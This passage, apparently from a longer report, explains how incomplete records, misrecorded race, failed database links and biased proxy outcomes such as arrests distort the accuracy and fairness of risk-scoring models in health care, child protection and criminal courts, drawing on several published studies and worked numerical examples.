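Akpinar and colleagues propose a repair in two steps, one for training and one for scoring. The training step changes the loss, which is the measure of error that software minimises when it fits a model. If m is the share of a group's true values that reach the database, then

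corrected loss = (1/m) × loss with the recorded value − ((1 − m)/m) × loss with the value set to zero

In the treatment example, m is 1 for group A, so its figures don't change. For group B, m is 0.5, which makes the first multiplier 2 and the second 1. The software therefore counts each of the 25 people with a recorded episode twice as treated and subtracts each of them once from the untreated. It counts each of the 75 people with a zero once as untreated. Group B now has 50 treated people with 2 × 7.5 = 15 crises, and 75 − 25 = 50 untreated people with 12.5 − 7.5 = 5 crises. These figures match the true ones and give the true risks of 30% for treated people and 10% for untreated people.

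The true weights alone would make matters worse, as they did after dropping rows, so the scoring step replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among the group's zeros:

fill-in value = (average recorded value ÷ m − average recorded value) ÷ share of recorded zeros

For group B this is (0.25 ÷ 0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or one third of an episode. That adds a third of 20 points to the score, raising it to 16.7%, the true risk of group B's zeros. Group A's zeros stay at zero and score 10%.

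Akpinar and colleagues tested the repair on the COMPAS data with erased convictions. It considerably reduced the disparity in selection rates, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. They did not apply it to the county birth records and left testing on real administrative data to future work.

The repaired model can still miss many people with the outcome, even if selection rates improve. In the treatment example, the repair produces the same scores as a model that uses group membership, so the county still misses 62.5% of group B's crises. With more inputs, the fill-in value can lift some of group B's members over the cut-off, but these are the people whose other entries are high, not necessarily those whose episodes are missing. Akpinar and colleagues measured selection rates and overall fit, but not how many people with the outcome the repaired model missed in each group.

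The software also needs data on each person's group to choose the fill-in value. A county with no field for private insurance cannot base the repair on insurance status, and using race this way could raise legal objections.

### When the reporting rate is wrong

Both steps depend on m, which can't be determined from the damaged field alone but can be determined with an outside source. Akpinar and colleagues suggest using a private insurer's claims to find out how common treatment really is among the privately insured.

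Without such a source, they estimate m from the data. They train a separate model to predict, from the other inputs and the outcome, whether a person's recorded value is above zero. They then average its predictions over the people whose recorded value is above zero, all of whom truly have a non-zero value. If the other inputs and the outcome were enough to establish that, the model's prediction for each of these people would be the chance that a true non-zero value is recorded, which is m.

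Usually the other details are weaker evidence than that, and the estimate is too low. When Akpinar and colleagues erased no COMPAS entries, the method estimated m at 0.81 on average instead of 1. They attribute this to the many defendants with no prior convictions. The estimates were better when they erased most of the entries. In the treatment example, where the outcome is the only other information, the method would give 0.53 for group A instead of 1, and 0.27 for group B instead of 0.5.

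When the estimated recording rate is too low, the repair adds episodes to records that are already complete. Suppose the county has the right rate for group B but uses 0.8 for group A. The software then treats a fifth of group A's episodes as missing and counts each zero in that group as a quarter of an episode. The mistake also distorts the weights the two groups share, so group B's scores change too.

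| People with a recorded zero | True risk | Score without repair | Score with correct rates | Score with 0.8 for group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12.9% |
| Group B | 16.7% | 14% | 16.7% | 14.8% |

Using the wrong rate removes most of the repair's benefit, though the scores are still slightly better than with no repair. An estimate that is too high errs in the opposite direction and fills only part of the gap. The COMPAS results used estimated rates, so the repair can tolerate some error. Akpinar and colleagues did not test how much, for example by using rates they knew to be wrong.

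### Deleting and restoring hospital records

Researchers who delete medical events from records to test a model should account for the connections between those events. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Getzen and Qi Long give the example of diabetes and insulin, which tend to appear in a real record together or not at all. If an experiment deletes the diagnosis but leaves the prescription, the model can still infer the disease, so the missing data looks less harmful than it would be in practice.

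Getzen and Long deleted related events together from real health records, varying the amount to imitate different levels of access to care. Models trained on the incomplete records predicted poorly for patients with less access. Predictions worsened more for Black patients than for white patients, notably for future hypertension and diabetes. They also report that existing methods, which ignore the links between events, underestimate the effect of missing data on fairness.

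In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues filled existing gaps in patient records rather than deleting data. They studied TriageGO, a tool that helps emergency staff decide which patients can safely wait. One of its inputs is the problem list, the part of a patient's record that names current and past conditions. If staff leave a condition off the list, nothing marks the omission. The data covered 61,782 visits by Black and non-Hispanic white patients to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2016 and 2017.

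Staff often add conditions to the list during a visit. Teeple and colleagues trained models on the lists as they stood at triage. They then scored each test patient twice, once with the triage list and once with the fuller list from the end of the visit. The results for predicting hospital admission were:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 77% → 83% | 74% → 80% |
| False negative rate | 42% → 27% | 39% → 23% |
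| False positive rate | 20% → 23% | 26% → 32% |

The fuller lists raised AUC and reduced false negatives for both groups. Neither improvement differed significantly by race for admission, emergency procedures or critical illness, although the difference in false negatives for admission came very close to statistical significance. The false positive rate rose more for white patients. False positives may have risen because the models had learned from sparse lists, so a fuller list made a patient look unusually ill. Teeple and colleagues conclude that gaps in the problem list probably do not cause large racial differences in this model's performance.

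This null result is weaker than it looks, because the experiment could measure the effect only of gaps that staff later filled, and staff filled more of them for white patients. At triage, the list was empty in about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end, it was still empty in 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of white patients' visits. Black patients were more likely to leave before anyone had seen them (15.1% against 12.6%), and a condition that no clinician looked for stayed off the list.

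Some of the added conditions may also have begun after triage, in which case no record could have included them. Teeple and colleagues repeated the analysis without adding sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that can develop in hospital, and the results did not change. Two of the researchers stood to earn royalties from the tool, and one of them worked for the company that licenses it.

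### Imputation and flags when the gaps are visible

A laboratory test that nobody ordered usually leaves a blank, which gives analysts more options than a false zero does, but many do not use them. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 risk tools built on health records did not account for missing data. Analysts also commonly fill in a normal value, assuming that a doctor would have ordered the test if anything had seemed wrong. This hides the missing test and can make a sick patient look healthy, and it is most misleading for patients whose doctors test too little.

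Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, compared four ways of handling missing values. The simplest replaces each missing value with the median across all patients. The second, multiple imputation, predicts each missing value from the patient's other values. The third adds the patient's group to that prediction. Statisticians often recommend this because it makes the "missing at random" assumption more believable. The fourth also gives the risk model a missingness flag for each test, an input that records whether the value was missing.

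They first simulated 10,100 patients, of whom about 100 belonged to a minority whose disease looked different from the majority's. They varied the reason for the missing tests:

- When minority patients had less access to tests, adding group membership to the imputation narrowed the gap in AUC between the groups. The minority's AUC differed by about 10 points between the two versions, while the AUC for the whole population barely moved.
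- When doctors followed guidelines based on the majority's symptoms, adding group membership made predictions for the minority worse.
- When doctors recorded a test only if they expected an abnormal result, adding group membership made no clear difference.

Flags for missing values worked better than group-based imputation when doctors recorded only the tests they expected to be abnormal, because a blank then carried information about the patient's health. The flags did harm when the blanks came from poor access to care.

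Jeanselme and colleagues then predicted deaths among 36,296 intensive care patients from 67 laboratory tests, and assumed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% with the highest scores. Multiple imputation had an AUC of 74% with or without group membership, but adding group membership halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in false negative rates between them and other patients. However, this version had the smallest gap in false negative rates between women and men of the four methods, so no method was the fairest for every group.

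Flags for missing values gave the best overall AUC in that experiment, at 79%. However, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023) found that, in a model of mortality risk for palliative care, flags produced larger racial disparities than multiple imputation or pattern submodels, which fit a separate model to each group of patients missing the same variables. Flags would have directed more palliative care to white patients. None of the three methods removed the disparities. Flags may have produced the largest ones because a missing value means different things for different patients. If doctors skip a test for healthy white patients but also for some sick Black patients, a model that treats every missing result as reassuring will underestimate risk among Black patients.

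Pattern submodels avoid imputation, but they split the data into small groups. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Predicting Hospitalization from a Whole-Person Health Score*, tried them on 1,000 patients at a North Carolina hospital. The inputs were ten measures of physical stress, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The patients fell into 18 patterns of missing values, the largest with 392 patients and the smallest with one. The submodels reached an AUC of 73% on the patients used to fit them but only 63% in cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of the fitting. Weavil and colleagues also combined the ten measures into a single score in several ways, including counting all missing values as healthy or all as unhealthy. The AUC varied by no more than about one point, and the best was 64%. They give these figures for all patients together, and the intensive care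 results show that a stable overall AUC can hide large differences in error between groups.

### How artificial gaps differ from real ones

In a deletion experiment, the researcher decides which group loses data, how much, and from which fields. The result shows what would happen if real records had gaps in the same pattern. It doesn't show which group has the worse records in a particular county, or how much of that group's data is missing.

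Akpinar and colleagues erased entries at random within each group in the public datasets. In real records, whether a value is missing often depends on the value itself, and then a repair can fail even with the correct reporting rate. Suppose that in the treatment example the more serious cases in group B went to private hospitals, so that the 25 people with unrecorded episodes have a 40% risk of a crisis and the 25 with recorded episodes have a 20% risk. The average is still 30%, and m is still 0.5. But the corrected loss relies on the recorded cases being typical of all cases, so it underestimates the effect of treatment and overestimates the risk of people without it. Without any repair, the model would score both groups' zeros at 16%. The repaired model scores group A's zeros at 15%, when their true risk is 10%, and group B's at 18.3%, when their true risk is 20%. The repair therefore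 removes only a sixth of group A's error, whereas it removed all of it when the gaps were random.

Researchers need a source that the gaps do not affect, such as a survey of the same people, to find out who is missing and how ill they were.

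## Comparisons of records with independent sources

Researchers can measure the gaps in a set of records by comparing it with another source on the same people, such as a survey, and counting how often the two disagree. If a survey asked Dana Reyes about hospital stays, she could report the nine days that the county's file shows as zero. The missing rate is the share of reported stays that do not appear in the file, and a difference in this rate between groups suggests which group's records are less complete. One minus the missing rate is m, the reporting rate used in the repair for false zeros.

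The result is only as good as the other source, and researchers have had to use sources of very uneven quality.

### Patients' reports and medical records

The All of Us programme, run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects surveys from volunteers and, if they agree, their medical records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the surveys with the records for 134,513 participants. (*Nature Health* published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.) One survey asked whether people had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the past year. About 43% reported trouble affording care and 35% had delayed it; many reported both. The study classified the 62,454 people who reported neither as having "standard care". People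 with poor access were younger on average, and more often female, Black or Hispanic.

Another survey asked participants about 37 health conditions. Zink and colleagues treated the answers as correct and counted a condition as missing if a participant reported it but it was not in their medical record. For 29 of the 37 conditions, the missing rate was significantly higher among people with poor access to care. For hypertension, it was 47% among people with poor access and 41% among the others, and for depression it was 64% and 60%.

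The records were incomplete in every group. Even among people with standard care, most who reported depression had no record of it, and the differences between the groups were small by comparison. But people with poor access were also ill more often. After adjustment for age, about 32% of them reported hypertension, compared with 27% of people with standard care. At those rates, a record showing no hypertension is wrong for roughly 18% of people with poor access and 13% of people with standard care.

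Some of the missing conditions may be recorded elsewhere, because the study had records only from clinics and hospitals that take part in All of Us. *Bias in medical AI* notes that poorer patients are more likely to use several institutions, which may keep their records in different systems. A hospital that scores patients from its own files also lacks records from other institutions, so missing conditions affect the score whether people went without care or got it elsewhere.

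Zink and colleagues built a model that used only medical records to predict which of 52,046 participants with no recorded diabetes would develop type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUC was 75% and did not differ significantly by access to care. But at the chosen cut-off, its false negative rate was higher for people with poor access. The model missed 34% of new cases among people with standard care, 42% among people who had trouble affording care and 43% among people who had delayed it. If a high score leads to an offer of early treatment, people with poor access would be offered it less often than they should be.

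That nine-point gap could plausibly be chance, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Only about 0.6% of the sample had a new diabetes diagnosis, or roughly 140 people with standard care and 130 who had delayed care. The 2024 version gives a margin of error of less than one point for each rate, which is about what the formula yields if the sample size is everyone in the group. The sample size should be only the people who developed diabetes.

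Zink and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding an indicator of who had standard care to the model made little difference. Adding the self-reported conditions helped much more. It cut the false negative rate among people who had trouble affording care from 42% to 31%, so the model identified roughly 18 more of about 160 cases. The gap between this group and people with standard care shrank greatly or disappeared.

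Some of those extra people may already have had diabetes. The study excluded anyone with diabetes on record, but apparently not people who reported it without a record, and the added self-reports seem to have included diabetes itself. If so, the model was partly predicting when a doctor would record a disease the patient already knew about. A clinic would still want to find these patients, but it could do so by asking people whether they have diabetes.

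### When people misreport

Self-reports are a weak check on records of anything people prefer to hide or do not know about. Zink and colleagues found that drug use disorder appeared only in the medical record more often than only in the patient's answers. The same was true of aortic aneurysm, a term that many patients may not recognise.

Surveys and administrative records can give very different rates of child protection investigations. *Involvement with Child Protective Services and Disconnection at Age 22* (2025) uses a survey that has followed nearly 4,900 children born in 20 large US cities between 1998 and 2000. Interviewers asked parents and other carers several times whether child protective services had contacted them, and asked the children themselves at 22. The study counted a family as investigated if anyone ever reported contact. Even so, the share of children with an investigation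 by age 18 was 49% below the national rate calculated from administrative records, and at age 15 it was 60% below. Treating the survey as the truth would imply that about half of the investigations on file never happened.

Racial differences in under-reporting largely disappeared when the survey sample was weighted. Without weights, the survey's rate at age 18 was 9% below the national figure for white children, 25% below for Hispanic children and 32% below for Black children. With weights that make the sample representative of births in large cities, the shortfalls were 46%, 46% and 43%. The survey deliberately included three times as many births to unmarried parents as to married parents, so it contained many poor families, who face more investigations. This probably raised the unweighted rate for white children enough to mask most of their under-reporting.

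These comparisons use totals, so they do not show which families failed to report contact. The study therefore estimates a probability of investigation for each child with no reported contact, based on family circumstances and on official rates for children of the same age and racial or ethnic group in the same state. It uses national rates where the survey had too few such children in a state. The choice of method affects the results. With the raw answers, young people from investigated families were about 5 percentage points more likely to be out of work and education at 22. With the estimated probabilities, the difference was about 6 points. When the researchers used a cut-off to turn each probability into a yes or no, the link was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

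The same objection applies to the medical records. Suppose the records miss 41% of hypertension cases in both groups, but 10% of the people with poor access who report hypertension do not have it. The records of that 10% are correct, but counting them as missing a diagnosis raises the group's missing rate to 47%, the figure in the study. An error of the same size would account for the difference in depression. People who cannot afford a doctor may be quicker to diagnose themselves. They may also have untested illnesses that appear in neither source, which would make their records look more complete than they are. Since the difference appeared for most of the 37 conditions, mistaken self-diagnosis is unlikely to explain all of it, but the estimated size of the difference could easily be wrong.

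### Race and ethnicity on file

Records can also misstate a person's group, which makes comparisons between groups wrong even if every other field is accurate. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, checked for this error in 220,832 child protection investigations in Michigan between 2008 and 2017. They matched about 96% of their sample to public school records, in which families state the child's race on enrolment. In the child protection file, investigators can change the entry for race.

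About 9% of the children whose families described them as white, and 11% of those whose families described them as Black, were recorded as a different race in the child protection file. Investigators seldom recorded white children as Black (0.6%) or Black children as white (1.5%). Most of the mismatched children were recorded as multiracial or as "other", a category that included Hispanic children and children with no race on file. Comparing totals would not reveal these mismatches, because both sources had 59% white and 23% Black children.

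Studies of racial disparity often compare only the children recorded as Black or white. To find out what this misses, Baron and colleagues relied on Michigan's practice of assigning investigators in rotation, which is close to random. Some investigators leave nearly every child at home, and their cases show how many children would come to further harm there, using a new investigation within six months as a sign of harm. The study can therefore compare Black and white children who face the same danger.

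Among children who would come to further harm at home, investigators placed Black children in foster care 8.3 percentage points more often than white children, based on the race their families reported. About 2 points of that gap, or 24%, came from children whom the records listed as multiracial or "other", so a study that dropped these children would miss that part of the gap. The 24% is a rough estimate because the 8.3-point gap has a standard error of 3.7 points. The higher placement rate may protect some Black children, since Baron and colleagues cite Michigan research in which foster care improved safety for children in borderline cases.

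The data do not support the suspicion that investigators relabel high-risk Black children to hide discrimination. Black children with a mismatched race had slightly fewer new investigations than other Black children (13.8% versus 14.3%).

The errors are much larger in criminal courts. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) linked court and prison records from 2000 to 2019 to race data held by the Census Bureau, mostly from census answers given by the people themselves or their families. They left out census answers from prisons and jails because staff may have copied those from the records being tested.

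| Group in Census Bureau data | Same group in court records | Same group in prison records |
|---|---|---|
| White | over 94% | over 94% |
| Black | over 96% | over 96% |
| Hispanic | 15–16% | 67% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | just over 25% | just over 25% |

When a court or prison labeled someone Hispanic, the census data agreed more than 94% of the time. But the courts had put most Hispanic defendants in another group, usually white. An auditor who checked only the people labeled Hispanic would find few errors and miss these.

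Recording Hispanic defendants as white can make the disparity between Black and white defendants look smaller than it is. Suppose a risk tool wrongly flags 20% of white defendants and 40% of both Black and Hispanic defendants. Out of every 100 defendants, 48 are white and 13 are Hispanic, but 11 of the 13 Hispanic defendants are recorded as white. The tool then wrongly flags about 24% of the defendants recorded as white, so the gap between Black and white defendants appears to be 16 percentage points instead of 20.

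Finlay and colleagues interviewed seven people who work with these records to find out why the errors persist. The race recorded in a file is usually the arresting officer's impression, taken from the police report. Courts have no proper use for this information, so nobody checks it. Correcting it takes formal paperwork, and prosecutors may hesitate to contradict the police report because the defence could argue that officers arrested the wrong person. Prisons have a reason to record race accurately because they consider it when trying to separate rival gangs, and they interview people on arrival.

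Some mismatches could come from linking records that belong to different people. Finlay and colleagues checked for this by comparing the sex recorded in each pair of linked records, and found that it agreed in at least 98% of pairs. This provides some reassurance, but the matching software also uses sex, so agreement would be high even if some links were wrong.

People sometimes change how they report their own race, so a mismatch between two records does not always mean that one is wrong. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to census data. Race and ethnicity were missing for 19.3% of patients and differed between the sources for 8.0%. The paper also cites research in which about 6% of people changed their own answer between the 2000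 and 2010 censuses, so clinics may be responsible for only part of the 8.0%. Changes of that size cannot explain the court data, where about 85% of Hispanic defendants were in the wrong group.

White, Black and Asian patients had the fewest mismatches in the primary care data, and American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients had the most. Missing and mismatched labels changed the estimated differences between groups for all 50 health outcomes in the study. For Pacific Islanders, the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses changed by 24%.

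### Criminal records

Self-reports of criminal history have limits, so Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The problem with criminal records*, compared private background checks with official state records. All 101 participants lived in New Jersey, where the state police link each entry to a person's fingerprints. The researchers bought one check from a federally regulated company and got another from an unregulated source of the kind that runs "people search" websites.

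On the regulated check, 60% of participants had at least one entry that was false according to the state record, and 90% had at least one omission. On the unregulated check, the figures were 50% and 92%. Stewart explains in the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* that private companies match people by name, alias and birth date instead of fingerprints. One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier, but the checks also listed charges, including attempted murder, against another man with a long record who had used a similar alias.

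Omissions were more common than false entries, so the checks may have understated many participants' records. An omission helps a job applicant, but a false entry can lead an employer to reject them. The participants do not represent the public, and a sample of 101 is too small to compare error rates between racial groups reliably.

The official records have errors too. Lageson's *Technical Advances in Background Checking and the Impact on Work Opportunities* examined the state records of 98 New Jersey residents. Fifteen had at least one case with no outcome on file. Thirteen had an arrest still marked as pending in court, often more than ten years later. A model that counts open cases would treat these arrests as current cases. To correct the record, the person has to find the original court papers, send them to the state police and pay $40.66 for each copy of the record.

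State records also omit real events. One participant, whom Lageson calls Carl, applied to have a 2005 conviction cleared from his record. The judge refused because Carl had not listed several other incidents, including two 2009 tickets for drinking and smoking in public. The state record he had relied on did not include the tickets because police had not fingerprinted him for them. If a private check had listed those tickets, they would have counted as false entries in a comparison with the state record. Some entries counted as errors in private checks may therefore be correct.

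### Failed links between databases

To test for linkage errors, researchers can check the software's matches against a trusted identifier, or take a population that should appear in both databases and count the people the software fails to match.

*Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations* linked Scottish census records to a health register. It matched 94.0% of 4.9 million people, but only 90.2% of people of mixed background and 83.1% of those recorded as "other ethnic group". In England, *Linkage of Maternity Hospital Episode Statistics data to birth registration and notification* linked birth records from 2005 to 2014 to hospital maternity records. It matched between 94% and 98% of births each year, but more than 5% of Black African babies had no match. The match rate was 95% in London and over 98% in most other regions. Many Black African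 families in England live in London, so the ethnic gap may partly reflect how London hospitals keep records.

People whose records fail to link can also be sicker than the rest, which makes the loss harder to correct. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* tested links between the hospital records of mothers and babies. Of the 297 babies whom the software failed to link, 30.3% had a medical condition, compared with 8.7% of those it linked correctly. Babies from ethnic minorities were also more common among the errors. A model built on the linked files would be trained on a healthier set of babies than the hospitals treated.

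Missed matches also make patients appear to return to hospital less often than they do. In the English children's intensive care records, *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* found that the matching rules understated readmissions by 3.8%. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* added a probabilistic step to the fixed rules for English hospital data. The new step recovered many matches in which the hospital's own patient number agreed but the postcode was missing, and it reduced bias in readmission estimates for ethnic minorities.

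A missing match is not always an error. *Peer advocacy and access to hospital care for people who are homeless* found hospital records for 229 of 311 homeless people in London (73.6%). People without UK citizenship were among those less likely to be matched. Some of the other 82 may have records under a misspelled name, and some may not have been to a hospital in the two years the study covered.

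### Differences between systems

The accuracy of a group's records can differ between systems. Courts label Black defendants correctly in more than 96% of cases, while Michigan's child protection file does so for 89% of Black children. Court data do not identify most Hispanic defendants as Hispanic, but prison records correctly identify two thirds of Hispanic prisoners, even though prisoners were defendants first. According to Finlay and colleagues, states with more Hispanic residents tend to record their ethnicity more accurately, but Florida, which has a large Hispanic population, correctly labels only a minority of Hispanic defendants and prisoners.

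Local practice seems to explain much of this. In the review *Data Linkage*, 13 of 14 studies found that linkage quality varied between hospitals or regions, a more consistent result than for ethnicity. Where minorities' records were linked less often, the studies gave reasons such as treatment at hospitals with less complete data or a missing social security number. An agency therefore cannot assume that a gap measured elsewhere applies to its own records.

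These comparisons probably understate the problem for the people with the worst records, because researchers often have to leave those people out. Barboi and colleagues could assign a pair of records to a racial or ethnic group only if both records listed the same one. In the largest of their Indiana databases, race was missing from 62% of records and ethnicity from 84%. Finlay and colleagues could link records only for people with a social security or taxpayer number, which excluded many undocumented immigrants.

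## When the recorded outcome is a poor measure

Even with complete and accurate inputs, a score is unreliable if the recorded outcome is a biased measure of what the model is meant to predict, a problem called label bias. Many models use arrests as a proxy for offending, medical bills for illness and foster placements for maltreatment. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists documented examples from courts, medicine and hiring, including schools that use value-added measures to hire teachers.

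### Equal offending and unequal arrests

Suppose a court scores 400 people for their risk of reoffending. Half live in district A and half in district B, and half of the people in each district are young. In both districts, 60% of the young people and 40% of the older people will commit one new offence. Police patrol district A heavily and arrest half of the people who reoffend there, but only a quarter of those who reoffend in district B. A model trained on arrests, with age and district as inputs, gives these scores:

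| | People | Reoffend | Rearrested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, district A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, district A | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| Young, district B | 100 | 60 | 15 | 15% |
| Older, district B | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10% |

The scores match the arrest rates exactly, so they are perfectly calibrated on the court's records. But older people in district A score higher than young people in district B, although they are less likely to reoffend. If the court detains everyone who scores 20% or more, it detains all 200 people from district A, half of whom would not have reoffended, and releases all 200 from district B, half of whom will reoffend. If the court instead gives people with high scores a place on a job scheme meant to prevent reoffending, district B is worse off, because none of its people get a place.

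An auditor who has only the court's records cannot find this mistake. The records would be identical if police arrested half of all reoffenders in both districts, and only 30 of the young people and 20 of the older people in district B reoffended. In that case the scores would rank everyone correctly. The auditor cannot distinguish the two situations with any test on those records, even if the court adds more cases. The auditor would see a large gap in false positive rates between the districts, but a real difference in offending would produce the same gap.

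### When an extra input makes a score worse

Suppose the court removes district from the model and uses age alone. Young people then score 22.5% and older people 15%. The AUC changes in opposite directions for the two outcomes:

| Inputs | AUC for arrests | AUC for offending |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 56% | 60% |
| Age and district | 63% | 55% |

On the court's records, district looks like a useful input, but it makes the model worse at predicting offending.

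Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this result. When analysts add an input to a model trained on a proxy outcome, the mean squared error for the true outcome changes by

(variance that the input adds to the predictions) − 2 × (covariance of the new predictions with the true outcome)

where both terms compare people who have the same values on the other inputs. The variance is never negative, so the extra input reduces the error only if it moves the predictions far enough in the right direction. In the example, district has no relation to offending among people of the same age. The covariance is therefore zero, and the error rises.

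The harm is greater when an input is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome. Arrest histories can easily produce this pattern. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, and one lives in a heavily policed district. That person probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to reoffend. But police are more likely to arrest that person again, so adding district to the model raises that person's risk score when it should lower it.

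Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with two models on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had real data on rearrests but not on reoffending, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location ranked people better if those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, while the model with location was better if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Analysts cannot tell from the county's data which assumption is right, so they would have to choose using outside evidence.

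The result applies only to systematic errors in the outcome. If the proxy differs from the true outcome by independent random noise, adding information generally improves the predictions.

### Estimating the offences behind the arrests

To measure the error in real tools, researchers need information about offences that did not lead to an arrest. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used two national surveys. One asks people about their own drug use and drink-driving, and the other asks victims about crimes against them. For each type of offence, and for groups defined by age, sex and race, they estimated the share of offences that lead to an arrest. They then calculated

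offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate

For example, if 5% of offences lead to an arrest, 100 arrests correspond to 2,000 offences, 1,900 of them without an arrest. Zilka and colleagues randomly assigned the estimated offences without an arrest to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, giving more to people with past arrests for the same type of offence.

They also worked out how 10,000 of these people would score on four real instruments with public formulas. Two are scales of the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool. The others are the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and a British tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. The researchers compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age, first matching them on arrests and then on arrests plus estimated offences. The table shows how much higher Black people scored, in percentage points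 of each tool's range:

| Instrument | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The direction of this result follows almost automatically from the survey data. All four instruments use criminal history, and if police arrest Black people more often per offence, a Black person with the same number of offences has more arrests on file. The simulation also estimates the size of the effect, but it does not estimate who would reoffend, so it cannot give the instruments' true error rates.

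The estimate also depends on the share of all offences committed by people with an arrest record, which the main analysis set at 100%, and on how strongly past arrests predict offences that police never discover. Neither can be determined from these data. Zilka and colleagues tried a range of values for both, and the gaps between Black and white people stayed fairly stable. They also had to apply national arrest rates to a single county. When they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gaps roughly doubled.

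The gaps between Hispanic and white people barely changed after matching on estimated offences. This result is not very informative, because the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to give reliable arrest rates. The researchers used the rates for white people instead, which removed any difference in arrest rates between the two groups for property and violent crime.

*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimated error rates for the VPRAI without data on whether defendants reoffended or missed a court date. The study used records of 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia, from 2016 to 2019, which contained the judge's decision and the information needed to reconstruct the tool's recommendation.

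The researchers treated this unknown outcome as a hidden variable, and the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of it. In their model, the hidden outcome depends on past missed court dates, unemployment, drug history and past violent arrests. The chance that the tool or the judge gets the outcome wrong depends on the defendant's race, and the judge's chance of error also depends on the tool's recommendation. An algorithm then finds the values that best fit the recorded recommendations and decisions.

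By this method, 17.9% of defendants would reoffend or miss court. Of these, the tool wrongly recommended releasing 14% of the Black defendants and 51% of the white defendants. Among defendants who would have done neither, judges detained 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.7% of white defendants.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that Black and white defendants with the same four risk factors have the same true risk. Race appears only in the parts of the model that describe errors, so if the two groups differ in some other relevant way, the model counts the difference as an error by the tool or the judge. The model also treats the risk factors as correct, which Hochstedler Webb and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the model overestimates the risk of Black defendants.

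Even a low rate of error in the recorded outcome can bias a risk assessment. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite earlier research on COMPAS, which found that errors in 4% to 7% of the arrest data could produce statistically significant bias against Black defendants.

### Missed court dates and follow-up periods

Pretrial tools usually predict missed court dates as well as new arrests. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the errors in both outcomes. US courts accept the risk of flight as a reason for detention, but the data count any missed date as a failure, whether the defendant fled or could not get time off work. In surveys, defendants give scheduling, work and transport problems as reasons for missing court, and these problems are related to race and class. A yes-or-no outcome also ignores the hearings a defendant attended, so someone who misses one hearing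 in ten counts the same as someone who misses them all.

The distinction between fleeing and missing court for other reasons affects what a court should do about a high score. Detention may prevent flight, but a defendant who lacks childcare or transport might need only help with these, or a text message reminder.

The COMPAS dataset's two-year follow-up also includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, which are not pretrial failures, and the follow-up periods differ between people who were rearrested and people who were not. These problems affect studies that treat the recorded outcomes as the truth more than they affect the deletion experiments of Akpinar and colleagues, which mostly replaced those outcomes with a model's predictions. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that when errors in the recorded outcomes differ by group, a fairness correction can make a model both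 less accurate and less fair on the true outcomes.

### Offences for which arrest is a better measure

Many researchers test risk tools against arrests for violent crime, which they consider less biased than other arrests. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for violence, and earlier studies found that the racial mix of violent offenders described by victims roughly matched that of people arrested.

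Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this with police reports from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They included incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
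| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Arrest data distort the comparison between Black and white offenders only slightly for murder and rape, but greatly for robbery and assault. A model trained on robbery and assault arrests would tend to underestimate the risk of Black offenders compared with white offenders, which is the opposite of what is usually expected.

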